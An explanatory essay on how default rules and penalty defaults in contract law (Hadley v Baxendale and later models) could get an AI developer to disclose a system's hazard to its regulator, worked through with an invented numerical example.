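# Getting a firm to tell its regulator what it knows: default rules, private information and AI safety

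## What the firm knows and what the regulator must decide

Safety regulation deals with products and activities that can hurt people other than the firm that profits from them, such as cars, chemicals, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A regulator must decide whether to allow them and on what conditions. The firm holds much of the information the regulator needs to decide well, and may benefit from withholding it. How to write rules that get such information disclosed is an old problem in contract law, environmental regulation and the economics of information.

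Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Their standard example is the used-car market, which George Akerlof analysed in 1970. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) sets it out in a few lines of algebra. In a simple example, half the cars on offer are good, and a buyer would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a bad one. Because he cannot tell them apart, he will offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners who value their good cars at $8,000 therefore keep them. Only bad cars reach the market, and sales of good cars that would have left both sides better off never happen.

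A regulator is in something like the buyer's position, except that the losses from a bad decision fall on outsiders. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, explain why the firm usually knows more than the regulator. Manufacturers learn about hazards from their own tests, from the complaints of customers and workers, and from understanding their products better than anyone else. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about those of vinyl chloride, decades before government did. The gap in knowledge tends to be even larger for remedies, since the firm runs the process that would have to change. Repeating the research is a poor substitute for getting the firm's own information. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to show that manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, its laboratory ran hundreds of rounds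 of tests on tobacco, paper and filters and found nothing useful. The agency soon found much better information inside the industry.

A regulator can sometimes order a firm to hand over what it knows, but only where the legislature has authorised the demand. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, had no general subpoena power for its tobacco rule. The regulator also has to know what to ask for, because firms that answer under compulsion rarely volunteer anything beyond exactly what was requested. The firm loses almost nothing by staying silent, while every fact it gives up may help the regulator to design and defend a stricter requirement later.

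The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, safety problems during development and internal test results among the things AI developers know and policymakers often do not.

### Types, claims and evidence

The firm knows which of several possible situations it is in, but the regulator cannot see this. That situation is called the firm's *type*. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of the theory by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), gives the example of a person who knows whether she can play the piano, while her listener does not.

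Anyone can claim that she plays. If every type would like the listener to believe that claim, the listener learns nothing from it. Hard evidence is information that the other side can verify once it sees it, so its holder can withhold it but cannot fake it. For example, a restaurant owner can leave his hygiene certificate in a drawer, but he cannot award himself an A.

Hard evidence can sometimes prove a claim but not its opposite. A pianist can prove her ability by playing a sonata, but banging on the keys doesn't prove inability, because a pianist could do that too. The pianist wants to show her proof. Safety is often harder, because a recorded failure can establish that a product is dangerous, but the firm that has the record would rather not produce it. The maker of a safe product can show only a run of clean tests, and the maker of a dangerous one may be able to show a few of those too.

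How much a regulator can learn from a firm's published test results depends on how many tests the firm ran. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of a model in which a sender sees a set of genuine but imperfect signals about the truth, may disclose only a few of them, and wants the receiver to think the truth as favourable as possible. The model predicts that the sender will disclose the most favourable signals. In the experiment, senders could disclose up to one signal or up to three, from a pool that ranged in size from that limit to 50. When the pool was no larger than the limit, senders often hid bad signals by disclosing fewer than they were allowed. When the pool was larger, they mostly stopped doing this and instead picked favourable signals to disclose. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but they remained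 too optimistic. A rule that obliges a firm to publish three test results would therefore do little if the firm has run 50. A real regulator may be worse placed than the receivers in the experiment, who knew the size of the pool.

Different types *pool* when they act alike, so that an observer cannot tell them apart, and *separate* when their choices reveal their types. For example, careful and accident-prone customers pool if an insurer sells everyone the same policy. The insurer could instead offer a choice between full cover at a high premium and a policy with a low premium and a deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears). The deductible matters much less to people who are unlikely to have a loss. If the premiums and deductible are set suitably, high-risk customers choose full cover and low-risk customers choose the cheaper policy, so the insurer can tell them apart without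 asking questions or requiring proof.

In Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's insurance model, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, pooling high-risk and low-risk customers under one policy cannot last, because a rival insurer could always lure the low-risk customers away with a policy that suits them better. A regulator normally has no rivals, so a pool of safe and dangerous firms can last unless the rules give a firm a reason to leave it.

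### Why regulation is partly a bargain

Regulators and firms often bargain, even though the regulator formally commands and the firm obeys. *Bartering Rationality in Regulation* (Winter 1985), which draws mostly on American and German cases, describes what each side can offer. The agency can decline to regulate, hold back an order, refrain from denying a permit or clear procedural obstacles. In return, the firm can offer partial compliance, money or some benefit that the agency may have no power to demand. For instance, a polluter might stop fighting in court and halve its emissions at once if the agency gives up its demand for an expensive scrubber that would have cut them further. Winter also studied the German city of Konstanz, where three large firms had a legal duty to discharge their sewage into the municipal system. The city never enforced its order. The firms sent some of their sewage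 through the system and withdrew a threat to relocate, and in return they got concessions on deadlines, costs and volumes.

American environmental and workplace law allows negotiation at several points. Caldart and Ashford (1999), in *Negotiation as a Means of Developing and Implementing Environmental and Occupational Health*, describe negotiation over the wording of a rule, over its application to a particular firm (such as through a permit or a waiver that gives the firm extra time to perfect a new technology), and over the settlement when a firm has broken it. Their account of a rule on wood-burning stoves shows how negotiators can reach a deal without resolving a factual question. Stoves with catalytic combusters could meet a stricter emission limit than stoves without them, at least when new, but they needed more maintenance and it was unclear whether they would stay that clean. The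 negotiating committee, which included industry representatives, left that question open, adopted the industry's position and proposed two standards.

Taking part in negotiations over a rule also does not stop a party from refusing to accept it later. Caldart and Ashford report that half of the twelve rules the US Environmental Protection Agency had completed through formal negotiation by 1996 faced a legal challenge, compared with 26% of all the rules it issued between 1987 and 1991.

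People who bargain can profit from private information, so they have a reason to withhold it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the example of sellers who claim high costs to raise the price. A firm that wants a waiver has the same reason to exaggerate what compliance would cost.

What a party can hold out for also depends on what happens if the talks fail, which the law strongly influences. A *default rule* is the rule that applies if the parties say or agree nothing else. For example, when a person dies without a will, the law divides the estate by a fixed scheme, which anyone can avoid by writing a will. In regulation, a permissive default lets the firm go ahead unless the regulator shows a reason to stop it. A legislature can instead keep the product off the market until the firm has made its case, or it can choose a *penalty default*, which is deliberately set at what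 a party does not want so that the party speaks up to escape it. The hazard is the same under each default, but the default determines who has to produce information to change the outcome, and therefore what the firm gives up by keeping quiet.

### A developer, a regulator and a safeguard

The following example is invented. Its amounts, in millions of dollars, were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real system's risk.

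A developer has built an AI system and wants to release it. Of such systems, 80% are low-hazard and 20% are high-hazard. The developer knows which type it has built. The regulator knows the percentages and all the other numbers, but not the type of this system. Release is worth 100 to the developer. An accident would cost outsiders 1,000, and the developer bears none of that loss unless the law requires it to. The developer can spend 40 on a safeguard that makes an accident less likely.

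| | Low-hazard (80%) | High-hazard (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident without the safeguard | 1% | 15% |
| Chance of an accident with the safeguard | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected cost without the safeguard | 10 | 150 |
| Expected cost with the safeguard (including the 40) | 45 | 60 |

The expected cost is the chance of an accident times 1,000, plus the price of the safeguard if the developer installs it. For a high-hazard system with the safeguard, that is 2% of 1,000 plus 40, or 60.

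A regulator who knew the system's type, and who counted a dollar of the firm's costs the same as a dollar of outsiders' losses, would not require the safeguard for the low-hazard system. The safeguard would cost 40 and prevent only 5 in expected harm, raising the total cost from 10 to 45. She would require it for the high-hazard system, where it prevents 130 in expected harm for the same 40 and lowers the total from 150 to 60. Under these rules both systems are worth releasing, since the benefit of 100 exceeds the total cost of each. The high-hazard system would not be worth releasing without the safeguard, because its expected harm would exceed its benefit by 50.

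Armstrong and Sappington's *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information* calls the corresponding result in its model the full-information outcome, meaning what the regulator would achieve if she knew what the firm knows. In that model, the firm is a monopolist with private information about its costs or its demand, and the regulator gives its profit less weight than the welfare of consumers. This report uses equal weights because they are simpler. The choice hardly matters here, since the regulator would make the same two decisions if she valued the firm's dollar at anything from one eighth of an outsider's dollar to a little over three times an outsider's dollar.

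The full-information outcome costs an average of 20 per system (80% of 10 plus 20% of 60). A regulator who cannot tell the two types apart and has to apply one rule to both does worse. If she lets every system be released without the safeguard, the average cost is 38. If she requires the safeguard for every system, it is 48, because four developers in five then spend 40 to prevent a loss of 5. She therefore does better to require nothing, even though she knows that one system in five should not be released without the safeguard. Learning the type would save an average of 18 per system, so she should spend no more than that to learn it.

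Her choice also depends on how common she thinks high-hazard systems are. Once their share passes 28%, requiring every developer to use the safeguard becomes the cheaper blunt rule. Anything that shifts her estimate, including a developer's silence, can therefore change her decision.

The developer's profit is 100 without the safeguard and 60 with it, whether its system is high-hazard or low-hazard. If the system is high-hazard and the regulator mistakes it for a low-hazard one, the developer gains 40 and outsiders lose 130 in expectation.

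Anyone writing a rule for this developer should first ask why it is silent. It may be protecting the 40, it may never have run the test, or it may fear that a competitor will read the answer. A rule that addresses one of these reasons can do nothing about the others. The rule-writer should then ask whether the system goes out anyway if the developer stays silent, whether the developer has to wait, and whether the regulator may assume the worst. That assumption can push firms with good news to disclose and leave the rest exposed, which economists call unraveling. It also matters whether anyone can check what the developer does say, because a log of failed tests and a bare assurance of low hazard call for different rules. Finally, the developer will want to know what the regulator will do with the answer before it gives one.

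## How a default rule lets the informed party stay silent

A party to a deal may know something that would increase the two sides' combined gain, yet do best by keeping it quiet. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), an article by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner on the default rules of contract law, explains why. Disclosing the information can increase the total gain but also give the other side grounds to ask for more of it. If the informed party would end up with less money by speaking, it is rational to stay silent. Economists and lawyers call this strategic withholding.

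Suppose a seller values a sweater at $50 and a buyer values it at $150, so a sale creates a gain of $100. The buyer would value the sweater at $200 if the seller took on an extra duty, which would cost the seller $10 to perform. With the duty, the gain is $140 ($200 less $50 less $10). Anyone who cared only about the total gain would want the duty in the contract.

Whether the buyer wants the duty depends on the price. Suppose the two would settle on $100 without it, each gaining $50. If she asks for the duty and they again split the gain evenly, the price rises to $130 and she gains $70. But the seller also learns from her request that she would pay up to $200, and he may hold out for more. At a price of $160, she keeps $40 of a $140 gain, when silence would have given her $50 of a $100 gain. She loses by asking if the price rises by more than $50, which is what the duty is worth to her.

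The default rule determines what the buyer gets if she doesn't ask. If the law included the duty in every sale, she would get it without revealing anything and pay the same price as every other buyer.

### The miller and the carrier

The standard case is *Hadley v Baxendale*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1854. The Hadleys ran a flour mill in Gloucester. When its crankshaft broke, they paid the carrier Pickford & Company, whose managing director was Baxendale, £2 4s to take it to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The shaft should have arrived the next day, but Pickford's London agents kept it for several days and then sent it on by canal. It arrived six days late, and the Hadleys sued for the profits they had lost while the mill stood idle.

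The court refused to award the Hadleys their lost profits. It held that someone who breaks a contract owes the losses that usually follow from the breach, and owes unusual losses only if both sides contemplated them when they made the contract. Most millers who sent off a broken shaft would not lose profits because it travelled slowly, and the court found that the Hadleys had not told the carrier that they would. But according to Bebchuk and Shavell (1991), in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*, the Hadleys' employee did tell Pickford's agent that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go at once, though nobody made a special contract.

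The rule is a default because the parties can agree on more or less liability. Common-law countries and France limit liability in roughly this way, while German law starts from full liability.

Suppose carriers were liable for every loss caused by late delivery. A miller with an unusual amount at stake would be fully compensated if his shaft arrived late, so he would have little reason to care about the risk of delay. If he told the carrier what he stood to lose, the carrier might charge him more. He would therefore stay silent and pay the same price as ordinary millers. The carrier would not know which shafts had more at stake, so it would take the same care with all of them, which would be too much for most and too little for his. Ordinary millers would cover part of the cost of his risk through the price they paid.

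Under the Hadley rule, a miller who doesn't tell the carrier that he would lose an unusual amount from a delay still pays the ordinary price, but he gets only ordinary compensation and bears the rest of the loss himself. This gives him a reason to speak up and pay extra for full cover, and the carrier then learns which shafts are urgent.

Bebchuk and Shavell turned this story into a formal model. Sellers can spend more on precautions to make performance more likely, but they cannot see which buyers belong to the minority that places a high value on performance. Sellers compete, so the price of each contract equals the cost of providing it, including the compensation they expect to pay. In the accompanying numerical example, 80% of buyers value performance at $50 and 20% at $500, for an average of $140. The last three columns of the table give the expected value of performance minus the cost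 of precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of performance | Buyer who values it at $50 | Buyer who values it at $500 | Average buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $20 | 70% | $15 | $330 | $78 |
| Intermediate | $30 | 80% | $10 | $370 | $82 |
| High | $50 | 90% | −$5 | $400 | $76 |

A seller who knows each buyer's type should take low precautions for the first kind of buyer and high precautions for the second, which yields $92 per buyer on average. A seller who knows only the average does best with intermediate precautions for everyone, which yields $82. The information is therefore worth $10 per buyer. Each disclosure costs $3, of which the buyer pays $1 and the seller $2.

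Under the Hadley rule, silent buyers pay $35, which covers low precautions and a 30% chance of owing $50. A high-value buyer who stays silent can expect $330 from the contract (70% of $500, plus 30% of $50, less the price). If she identifies herself, the price rises to $102, but the seller takes high precautions and owes her the full $500 if he fails. That leaves her with $397, so she identifies herself. Because the 20% of buyers with high values speak, the seller can infer that the silent 80% have low values. This communication costs an average of 60 cents per buyer.

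Full liability works less well, even in cases where the information comes out. If everyone kept quiet, sellers would have to charge $58, even to high-value buyers, whose contracts cost $100 to provide. Ordinary buyers would be overpaying by $23. Since it costs only $3 to say so, they identify themselves and ask for a cheaper contract with limited liability. This reveals who the high-value buyers are, because only they stay silent. But 80% of buyers have had to speak instead of 20%, at an average cost of $2.40 across all buyers.

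High-value buyers can therefore stay hidden under full liability only as long as ordinary buyers don't find it worthwhile to opt out. *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis 2005) gives an example in which they don't. An ordinary buyer would gain $10 from a cheaper and less careful service, but negotiating it would cost him $15. Under full liability everyone stays silent, and 100 buyers get a total value of $18,050. Under the Hadley rule, each high-value buyer can gain $25 by spending $10 to speak up, so they all do, and the total rises to $19,375. In this example 65 of the 100 buyers have high values and would prefer full liability, so a rule that most buyers dislike can still make buyers as a group better off.

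Bebchuk and Shavell's general result is that the Hadley rule gets the information shared with the least effort whenever it is worth the effort of sharing. When it isn't, either rule may be better. Under the Hadley rule, sellers owe silent buyers only for ordinary losses, so they may take too little care with them, and some buyers may speak up even when the extra care isn't worth the effort of speaking.

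### When speaking raises the price

Much of this depends on competition. Bebchuk and Shavell's high-value buyer gains $67 by speaking because competition among sellers keeps the price at $102. If a seller without rivals could charge her more than $169 once he knew her type, and silent buyers still paid $35, she would do better by staying silent, even under the Hadley rule.

Johnston, in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990), built a broader objection on this point. He thought the earlier models had left out most of what people mean by bargaining. A shipper haggling with a carrier wants to seem unable to pay much, but the Hadley rule encourages her to reveal that she can pay a lot.

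In his first model, a carrier with some power over its price makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It doesn't know how much the shipper values delivery, so it sets a price that leaves shippers who value it highly with a sizeable gain. If such a shipper credibly revealed how much she valued delivery, the carrier would offer full cover at a price that took all of that gain, so she stays silent under either default.

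A shipper with a low value is in a different position, especially under full liability, because the carrier's price may then be too high for her to accept. She loses nothing by asking for a cheaper contract with less cover, and her threat to walk away is believable. The carrier, in turn, may win a customer it would otherwise have lost. A shipper who threatens to walk away unless she gets a more expensive contract with more cover must be bluffing, since anyone willing to buy that contract would rather take the cheap one than have none. Johnston concluded that parties will often find it easier to bargain down from broad liability than up from narrow liability, the reverse of what the usual reading of *Hadley* predicts.

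This first model assumes that the carrier takes the same care whatever the shipper tells it, so disclosure only moves money from one side to the other. Johnston acknowledges that the shipper's problem is less acute when the carrier can respond with better precautions, because disclosure then creates a gain for the two sides to divide. But he adds that the carrier also has private information about how often it fails to deliver. To sell extra cover, it must persuade the shipper that failure is fairly likely, which can discourage her from hiring it at all.

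Bebchuk and Shavell cite Johnston's work and say in a footnote that a monopolistic market would not qualitatively change their conclusions. That seems too strong. Their buyer speaks because she keeps the gain that her information creates, and a seller with enough power over the price can take that gain from her. There is little evidence on how often this happens.

Johnston surveyed hundreds of cases on consequential losses spanning about 120 years and found almost none in which the injured party claimed to have warned the other side of an unusually large loss. In one exception, a customer said it had told a shipping company exactly what a failed delivery would mean, and the company had replied that it could not guarantee delivery at a particular time or place. The survey gives his view some support but is a weak test of it. He concedes that courts had come to read *Hadley* generously, so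 shippers could often recover large losses without having said much. People who speak up and get a clause fixing the damages also leave less for a court to decide, so they may rarely appear in reported cases.

Geis tested the Hadley rule using data on what people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a piece of pound cake and a pen, and simulated the values he could not observe. The rule outperformed full liability in all three markets. But he assumed perfect competition and warned that sellers' market power might change the result, so his findings do not answer Johnston's objection. Barry Adler raises the other main objection, that a party may stay silent even under a rule designed to make it speak. He reports in *Hadley reprise* that Ayres, Gertner, Bebchuk and Shavell all accept that this can happen.

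### Silence under a permissive default

In the invented example of the AI developer, a regulator who hears nothing from the developer knows only the averages. Under a permissive default, she doesn't require the safeguard for any system, because the expected cost is $38 million per system, compared with $48 million if she required it for all of them.

This is the best possible result for the developer of a high-hazard system. If the developer disclosed what it knew, the regulator would require the safeguard for that system.

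| High-hazard system | Developer | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stays silent, no safeguard | 100 | −150 | −50 |
| Developer discloses, regulator requires safeguard | 60 | −20 | 40 |

Disclosure would raise the total by 90, but the firm, which alone can disclose, would lose 40, so it faces the same disincentive as the speaker in the sweater case. In this case, silence also means that a release that would have been worth having does net harm instead. The expected social loss from silence across all systems is 18, the amount a fully informed regulator would save.

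This result does not depend on the cost of communicating. Bebchuk and Shavell thought the Hadley rule would make little difference to contracts that the parties discuss at length, because adding one more clause takes little extra work. Similarly, a developer that already deals with a regulator could report a test result at almost no cost, but it would still keep quiet to avoid the 40.

Low-hazard developers also have no reason to identify themselves, which would expose the high-hazard developers by elimination. In the contract model, ordinary buyers were overpaying and could save money by identifying themselves. Under a permissive default, a low-hazard developer already releases its system without the safeguard and earns 100. It gains nothing by proving that its system is safe, so it stays silent too, and the regulator cannot infer from silence that a developer is high-hazard.

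The regulator is also more like Johnston's carrier than like a seller in a competitive market, because the developer cannot take its bad news to a rival regulator who would ask for less. She does not keep the 40 herself, though.

In a contract, most of the people affected by the information are parties to the deal. Geis's welfare calculations, for example, count only buyers and sellers. In the developer's case, outsiders suffer almost all the harm from silence. They would gain 130 from disclosure, more than three times what the developer would lose, so in principle they could pay it to disclose. But they don't know who will be hurt, or that the developer has anything to tell them.

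The regulator could pay on their behalf, but Johnston notes that a reward for admitting to high stakes also attracts people whose stakes are low, unless someone can check the claim afterwards. If the regulator offered 45 to any developer that declared its system high-hazard and installed the safeguard, a low-hazard developer would do the same and gain 5. Designing an offer that only high-hazard developers will accept takes more care, and the regulator often needs a menu of offers.

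A regulator also can't simply copy the Hadley rule, because there the party with the information is the potential victim. The miller speaks because he would otherwise bear his own uncompensated loss. The developer is the potential injurer, so limiting what accident victims could recover would give it less reason to speak, and the victims would have nothing to tell the developer. Bebchuk and Shavell make a similar point about accidents between strangers, where limiting the victim's compensation cannot prompt a useful warning because the two sides generally don't communicate before the harm occurs. To give the developer the miller's incentive, a rule has to make the developer itself lose by staying silent, and in this example the loss has to exceed 40.

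The regulator can write the default, as far as the legislature allows, whereas the miller and the carrier took theirs from a court and could only bargain around it. She can decide when a developer has to speak and what happens if it says nothing. Bebchuk and Shavell show why the timing matters. If a buyer could claim full compensation by giving notice after the contract was signed, he would keep quiet while the price was being set and speak only afterwards, when it might be too late for the seller to take more care. A developer that could satisfy a disclosure rule after release would have the same reason to wait.

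A permissive default also relies on the regulator to know that there is something to look for. In the example, she knows that a fifth of systems are high-hazard. If she believed that every system was low-hazard, she would put the expected cost of leaving them alone at 10 each and see no reason to ask questions, and developers would not correct her. Bebchuk and Shavell find the same weakness in full liability when sellers don't know that high-value buyers exist. No buyer then has a reason to speak, so sellers never learn. Under the Hadley rule, a high-value buyer loses by staying silent and so comes forward without being asked, even if sellers don't know that such buyers exist.

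## Choosing what happens when the firm says nothing

Ayres and Gertner coined the term penalty default for a rule that makes the informed party lose by staying silent. Lawyers had traditionally thought that a court filling a gap in a contract should supply the term that fully informed parties would have chosen, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, explains that a penalty default gives up this saving because the information it draws out may be worth more.

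A lawmaker cannot avoid choosing a default by having no rule. A court that refused to enforce any incomplete contract would still be applying a default, as the legal reference site FindLaw notes, because the refusal settles what the parties owe each other. Likewise, a regulator with no rule about silent developers in effect has a permissive one.

Anyone drafting a penalty default has to decide whom it binds, how much silence costs and what a firm must do to escape.

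### Whom the penalty should bind

When a default is meant to inform the other side, it should penalize the party that has the information, because only that party can disclose it. In *Hadley* that party is the miller. The missing information can also be about the law. A real-estate broker usually knows what a contract will mean if it doesn't address some point, and the seller often doesn't. Adler cites Ayres and Gertner's suggestion that the default could therefore be set against the broker, who would have to raise the point with the seller to avoid it.

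Sometimes the two parties know everything they need to, and only a court lacks the information. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly all American states, if the parties leave out the price, the court supplies a reasonable one as of the time of delivery, as Boardman (2013) notes in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*. If they leave out the quantity, the court generally refuses to enforce the contract, as though they had agreed on a quantity of zero. A court can look up a market price, but it would struggle to find out how many tons two firms had in mind, and the firms could easily have written the number down.

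The zero-quantity rule penalises both sides because either could have filled the gap. If the omission hurt only the buyer, a seller might be glad to leave the quantity out and argue about it later. Adler says the rule is meant to get parties to write fuller contracts instead of leaving publicly subsidised courts to fill in the missing terms.

In the AI example, the penalty should fall on the developer. A penalty on both sides would suit the different problem of informal bargains between an agency and a firm. If a concession had no legal force until both sides published its terms, neither could rely on a private understanding, and courts and outsiders could see what they had agreed.

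### Whether contract law has any penalty defaults

The Hadley rule and the zero-quantity rule are the usual examples, but lawyers disagree about whether contract law actually contains penalty defaults. Posner (2006) argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* that it does not, and Boardman quotes him calling the idea "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". At the same symposium, Maskin asked in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* whether theory gives any reason to want them. Ayres (2006) replied to both in *Ya-Huh* that penalty defaults do exist and should. He discussed dozens of applications, drawn from both existing law and academic proposals.

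Part of the dispute is over which rules count as penalty defaults. Boardman considers whether *contra proferentem* does. Under this doctrine, a court reads an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. Posner had concluded that it is not a penalty default. It might not be one because the parties cannot really opt out, because most of them would want the rule anyway, or because it is just a guide to reading words. Boardman concludes that in insurance it is a penalty default, though it works in neither of the ways earlier writers had described. Many courts say they apply it to punish insurers for unclear policies and so get them to write clearer ones.

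By 1999 Adler could count more than a hundred articles that used the term, but Boardman found only about nine court decisions that cited the idea. Courts can apply a penalty default without calling it one, so the low count doesn't prove Posner right. The dispute matters less to a regulator than to a contract scholar, because the regulator is writing a new rule and doesn't need to find one in old cases. But it means contract law can offer her little evidence on how well such rules work.

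### How much silence must cost

In the running example, disclosure leaves a high-hazard developer with 60, so silence must leave it with less. If disclosure has a cost, such as preparing the evidence, silence must leave the developer with less than 60 minus that cost. A low-hazard developer that proves its hazard is low can release without the safeguard, so it keeps 100 minus the cost of the proof.

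The table compares four defaults on the assumption that the regulator can check what developers file, so a high-hazard developer cannot pass its system off as a low-hazard one.

| What happens if the developer says nothing | What it keeps | High-hazard developer | Low-hazard developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without conditions | 100 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Restricted release | 70 | Stays silent | Speaks if that costs less than 30 |
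| Release with a charge of 45 | 55 | Speaks if that costs less than 5 | Speaks if that costs less than 45 |
| No release until the developer establishes the risk | 0 | Speaks if that costs less than 60 | Speaks if that costs less than 100 |

The restricted release costs a silent developer 30, but the safeguard costs 40, so a high-hazard developer would rather accept the restriction than admit what it knows. The drafter has to compare what the firm gets by staying silent with what it would get by disclosing. It is easy to compare silence with an unrestricted release instead, which makes the restriction look like a real penalty.

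In theory, the default doesn't have to leave silent developers with zero. If every developer discloses, nobody bears the penalty, and a default that left silent developers with 59 would work as well as a ban, provided that disclosure was free. However, a real regulator would not know the developer's costs this precisely. If the safeguard turned out to cost 50, the high-hazard developer would be left with 50 if it disclosed and 55 if it stayed silent and paid the charge of 45, so the charge would no longer work. The ban would still work until the combined cost of the safeguard and disclosure reached 100, at which point the release would no longer be worth anything to the developer.

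Even a ban gives a developer no reason to disclose what it knows if the regulator would forbid its system with or without the safeguard, because the developer gets nothing whether it speaks or stays silent. Outsiders are safe from that system because it stays off the market, but the regulator learns nothing that could help her recognise the same danger in a competitor's product.

With more than two types, a harsher default can be worse. Oren Bar-Gill (2006), in *Quantifying Foreseeability*, calculated the best default cap on damages in a competitive market with a continuous range of buyers. When communication was cheap, the best cap was significantly higher than the average buyer's loss, and so milder than a cap set at that average. Wherever the cap is set in such a market, some buyers with losses just above it will not find it worthwhile to opt out, and they bear the part of their loss that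 exceeds the cap.

### When the dangerous firm accepts the penalty

Adler objects that a party with something to hide may accept the penalty and stay silent. In the usual account of *Hadley*, a shipper with a lot at stake gains nothing from passing as an ordinary one. Adler points out that this is true only if every shipper is certain to suffer a loss when a delivery fails. In reality, a failed delivery may cause no loss, and some shippers are expensive to serve because they are more likely to suffer one.

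In his example, a failed delivery gives a low-value shipper a 60% chance of losing $100 in profits and a high-value shipper a 90% chance of losing $200. The default caps compensation for lost profits at $100. For each failed delivery, the carrier can then expect to pay $60 to a low-value shipper and $90 to a high-value one.

Suppose that four in five shippers are low-value, the same proportion as in the AI example. A carrier that cannot tell them apart charges everyone the average cost of cover, which is $66. A high-value shipper who says nothing therefore gets cover worth $90 for $66, and the low-value shippers pay the other $24. If she asks for full cover, she reveals that she is a high-value shipper, because low-value shippers have no use for it. The carrier then charges her the $180 it expects to pay her. That is a fair price, but she loses the $24 subsidy. In return, her goods are handled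 more carefully, and she will speak only if that is worth more to her than the subsidy.

Johnston's shipper stays silent because the carrier could use its market power against her. Adler's shipper stays silent even though carriers compete and charge only what it costs them to serve her, and she may do so even if telling them about her potential loss would take no time or money. The carrier is also unlikely to learn afterwards that she had more at stake, because she can claim $100 and not mention the rest of her loss.

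Her decision also depends on what other high-value shippers do. If 20 of 100 shippers are high-value and 15 of them speak up and leave the pool, the average expected payment to the remaining shippers falls to about $62, and the subsidy for each of the five high-value shippers who stay rises to about $28. The larger subsidy makes staying more attractive, but carriers will also take less care with the packages in the pool, which makes it less attractive. Adler shows that the market can settle at a point where some high-value shippers speak and others don't. His model cannot predict which ones will speak, or whether the market will reach that point.

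The restricted release creates the same problem for the regulator. A high-hazard developer prefers the 70 it gets from silence to the 60 it gets from disclosure, but it can hide only if the low-hazard developers stay silent too. If they can prove that their hazard is low for less than 30, they disclose, and everyone can tell that the silent developers are high-hazard. If proof costs them more than 30, they stay silent. At a cost of 35, for example, disclosure leaves them with 65 and silence with 70. The regulator then learns nothing beyond the averages it already knew.

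The regulator is worse off than if she had no penalty. Suppose the restriction limits a release to 70% of its customers and reduces both the developer's gain and the expected harm in proportion. Society then loses 37 from a low-hazard system (30 in lost gains and 7 in expected harm) and 135 from a high-hazard system (30 in lost gains and 105 in expected harm).

| Rule | Average cost per system |
|---|---|
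| The regulator knows each type | 20 |
| Release without conditions | 38 |
| Safeguard for every system | 48 |
| Restricted release, with every developer silent | 56.6 |

Adler makes the general point that a penalty which parties bear, instead of escaping, has failed at its job and still imposes its cost.

Adler also extends the argument from people who may suffer harm to people who may cause it, as a developer might. He thought it obvious that someone likely to injure others would not volunteer that fact. Outside the law of damages, he could find no fully described penalty default that would separate such people from the rest, because few contract terms hurt one type much more than another. A regulator can do more than a contract term can, because she can refuse permission altogether. If the default is a ban, a developer gains nothing by staying silent along with the others, so Adler's objection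 has much more force against a moderate penalty than against a ban.

Adler's worry about information applies to both. To predict whether parties will speak, a lawmaker has to know how likely each type is to suffer each level of loss, and averages are not enough. Adler compares this to asking Americans about men's heights. Most could guess the average, but few would know what share of men are taller than six feet five. The regulator who chose the restricted release would have to know whether proof costs a low-hazard developer more or less than 30, which is the kind of fact developers know and she doesn't. Schwartz and Scott (2020) find the same difficulty in commercial law generally. The drafters of its default rules could not get the local knowledge that efficient rules required, so they supplied broad standards instead.

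To remove the subsidy, Adler considers having the law award every silent shipper the same fixed sum after a failed delivery, whatever she actually lost. A high-value shipper would then collect no more than anyone else and would have no reason to hide her value. But people who had lost nothing could profit by inventing or exaggerating a breach, and those with unusually bad luck would not be fully compensated.

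The scholars whose models Adler criticised answered in the same volume. Bebchuk and Shavell (1999), in *Reconsidering Contractual Liability and the Incentive to Reveal Information*, called his model a natural extension of theirs. Both they and Ayres and Gertner replied that such pools are neither inevitable nor necessarily common. Adler emphatically agreed. An earlier draft of his article had suggested that the uncertainty favoured a return to the traditional approach, but he removed the suggestion because he could not say what the advantage would be. He still maintained that penalty defaults work in fewer situations than people had thought, and that it is harder to tell which situations those are.

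Geis's later simulations give some idea of when the problem is serious. The Hadley rule was no longer the better one when high-value buyers were much more likely than others to suffer a loss, which is the situation Adler described.

### What counts as getting out

A default also needs rules for opting out of it. In 2012 Ayres, in *Regulating Opt-Out*, complained that scholars had spent two decades on what defaults should be and hardly any time on how people may opt out of them. He called the conditions for replacing a default *altering rules*. For example, American sales law adds a warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are of ordinary quality, to many sales. A seller can exclude it by including a clause that mentions "merchantability" or by selling the goods "with all faults".

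Ayres gives two reasons not to make opting out of a default as easy as possible. The first is that an easy opt-out can lead to mistakes, either by a party who doesn't understand what it has given up or by a court that misreads what the parties meant. A lawmaker can reduce these mistakes by requiring clear wording, making the parties state their reasons, or making the less expert party learn about the term and pass a test. The second is that opting out can harm outsiders. If the harm isn't bad enough to justify banning opt-outs altogether, the lawmaker can create what Ayres calls a sticky default, which is difficult enough to opt out of that only parties with a strong reason will do so.

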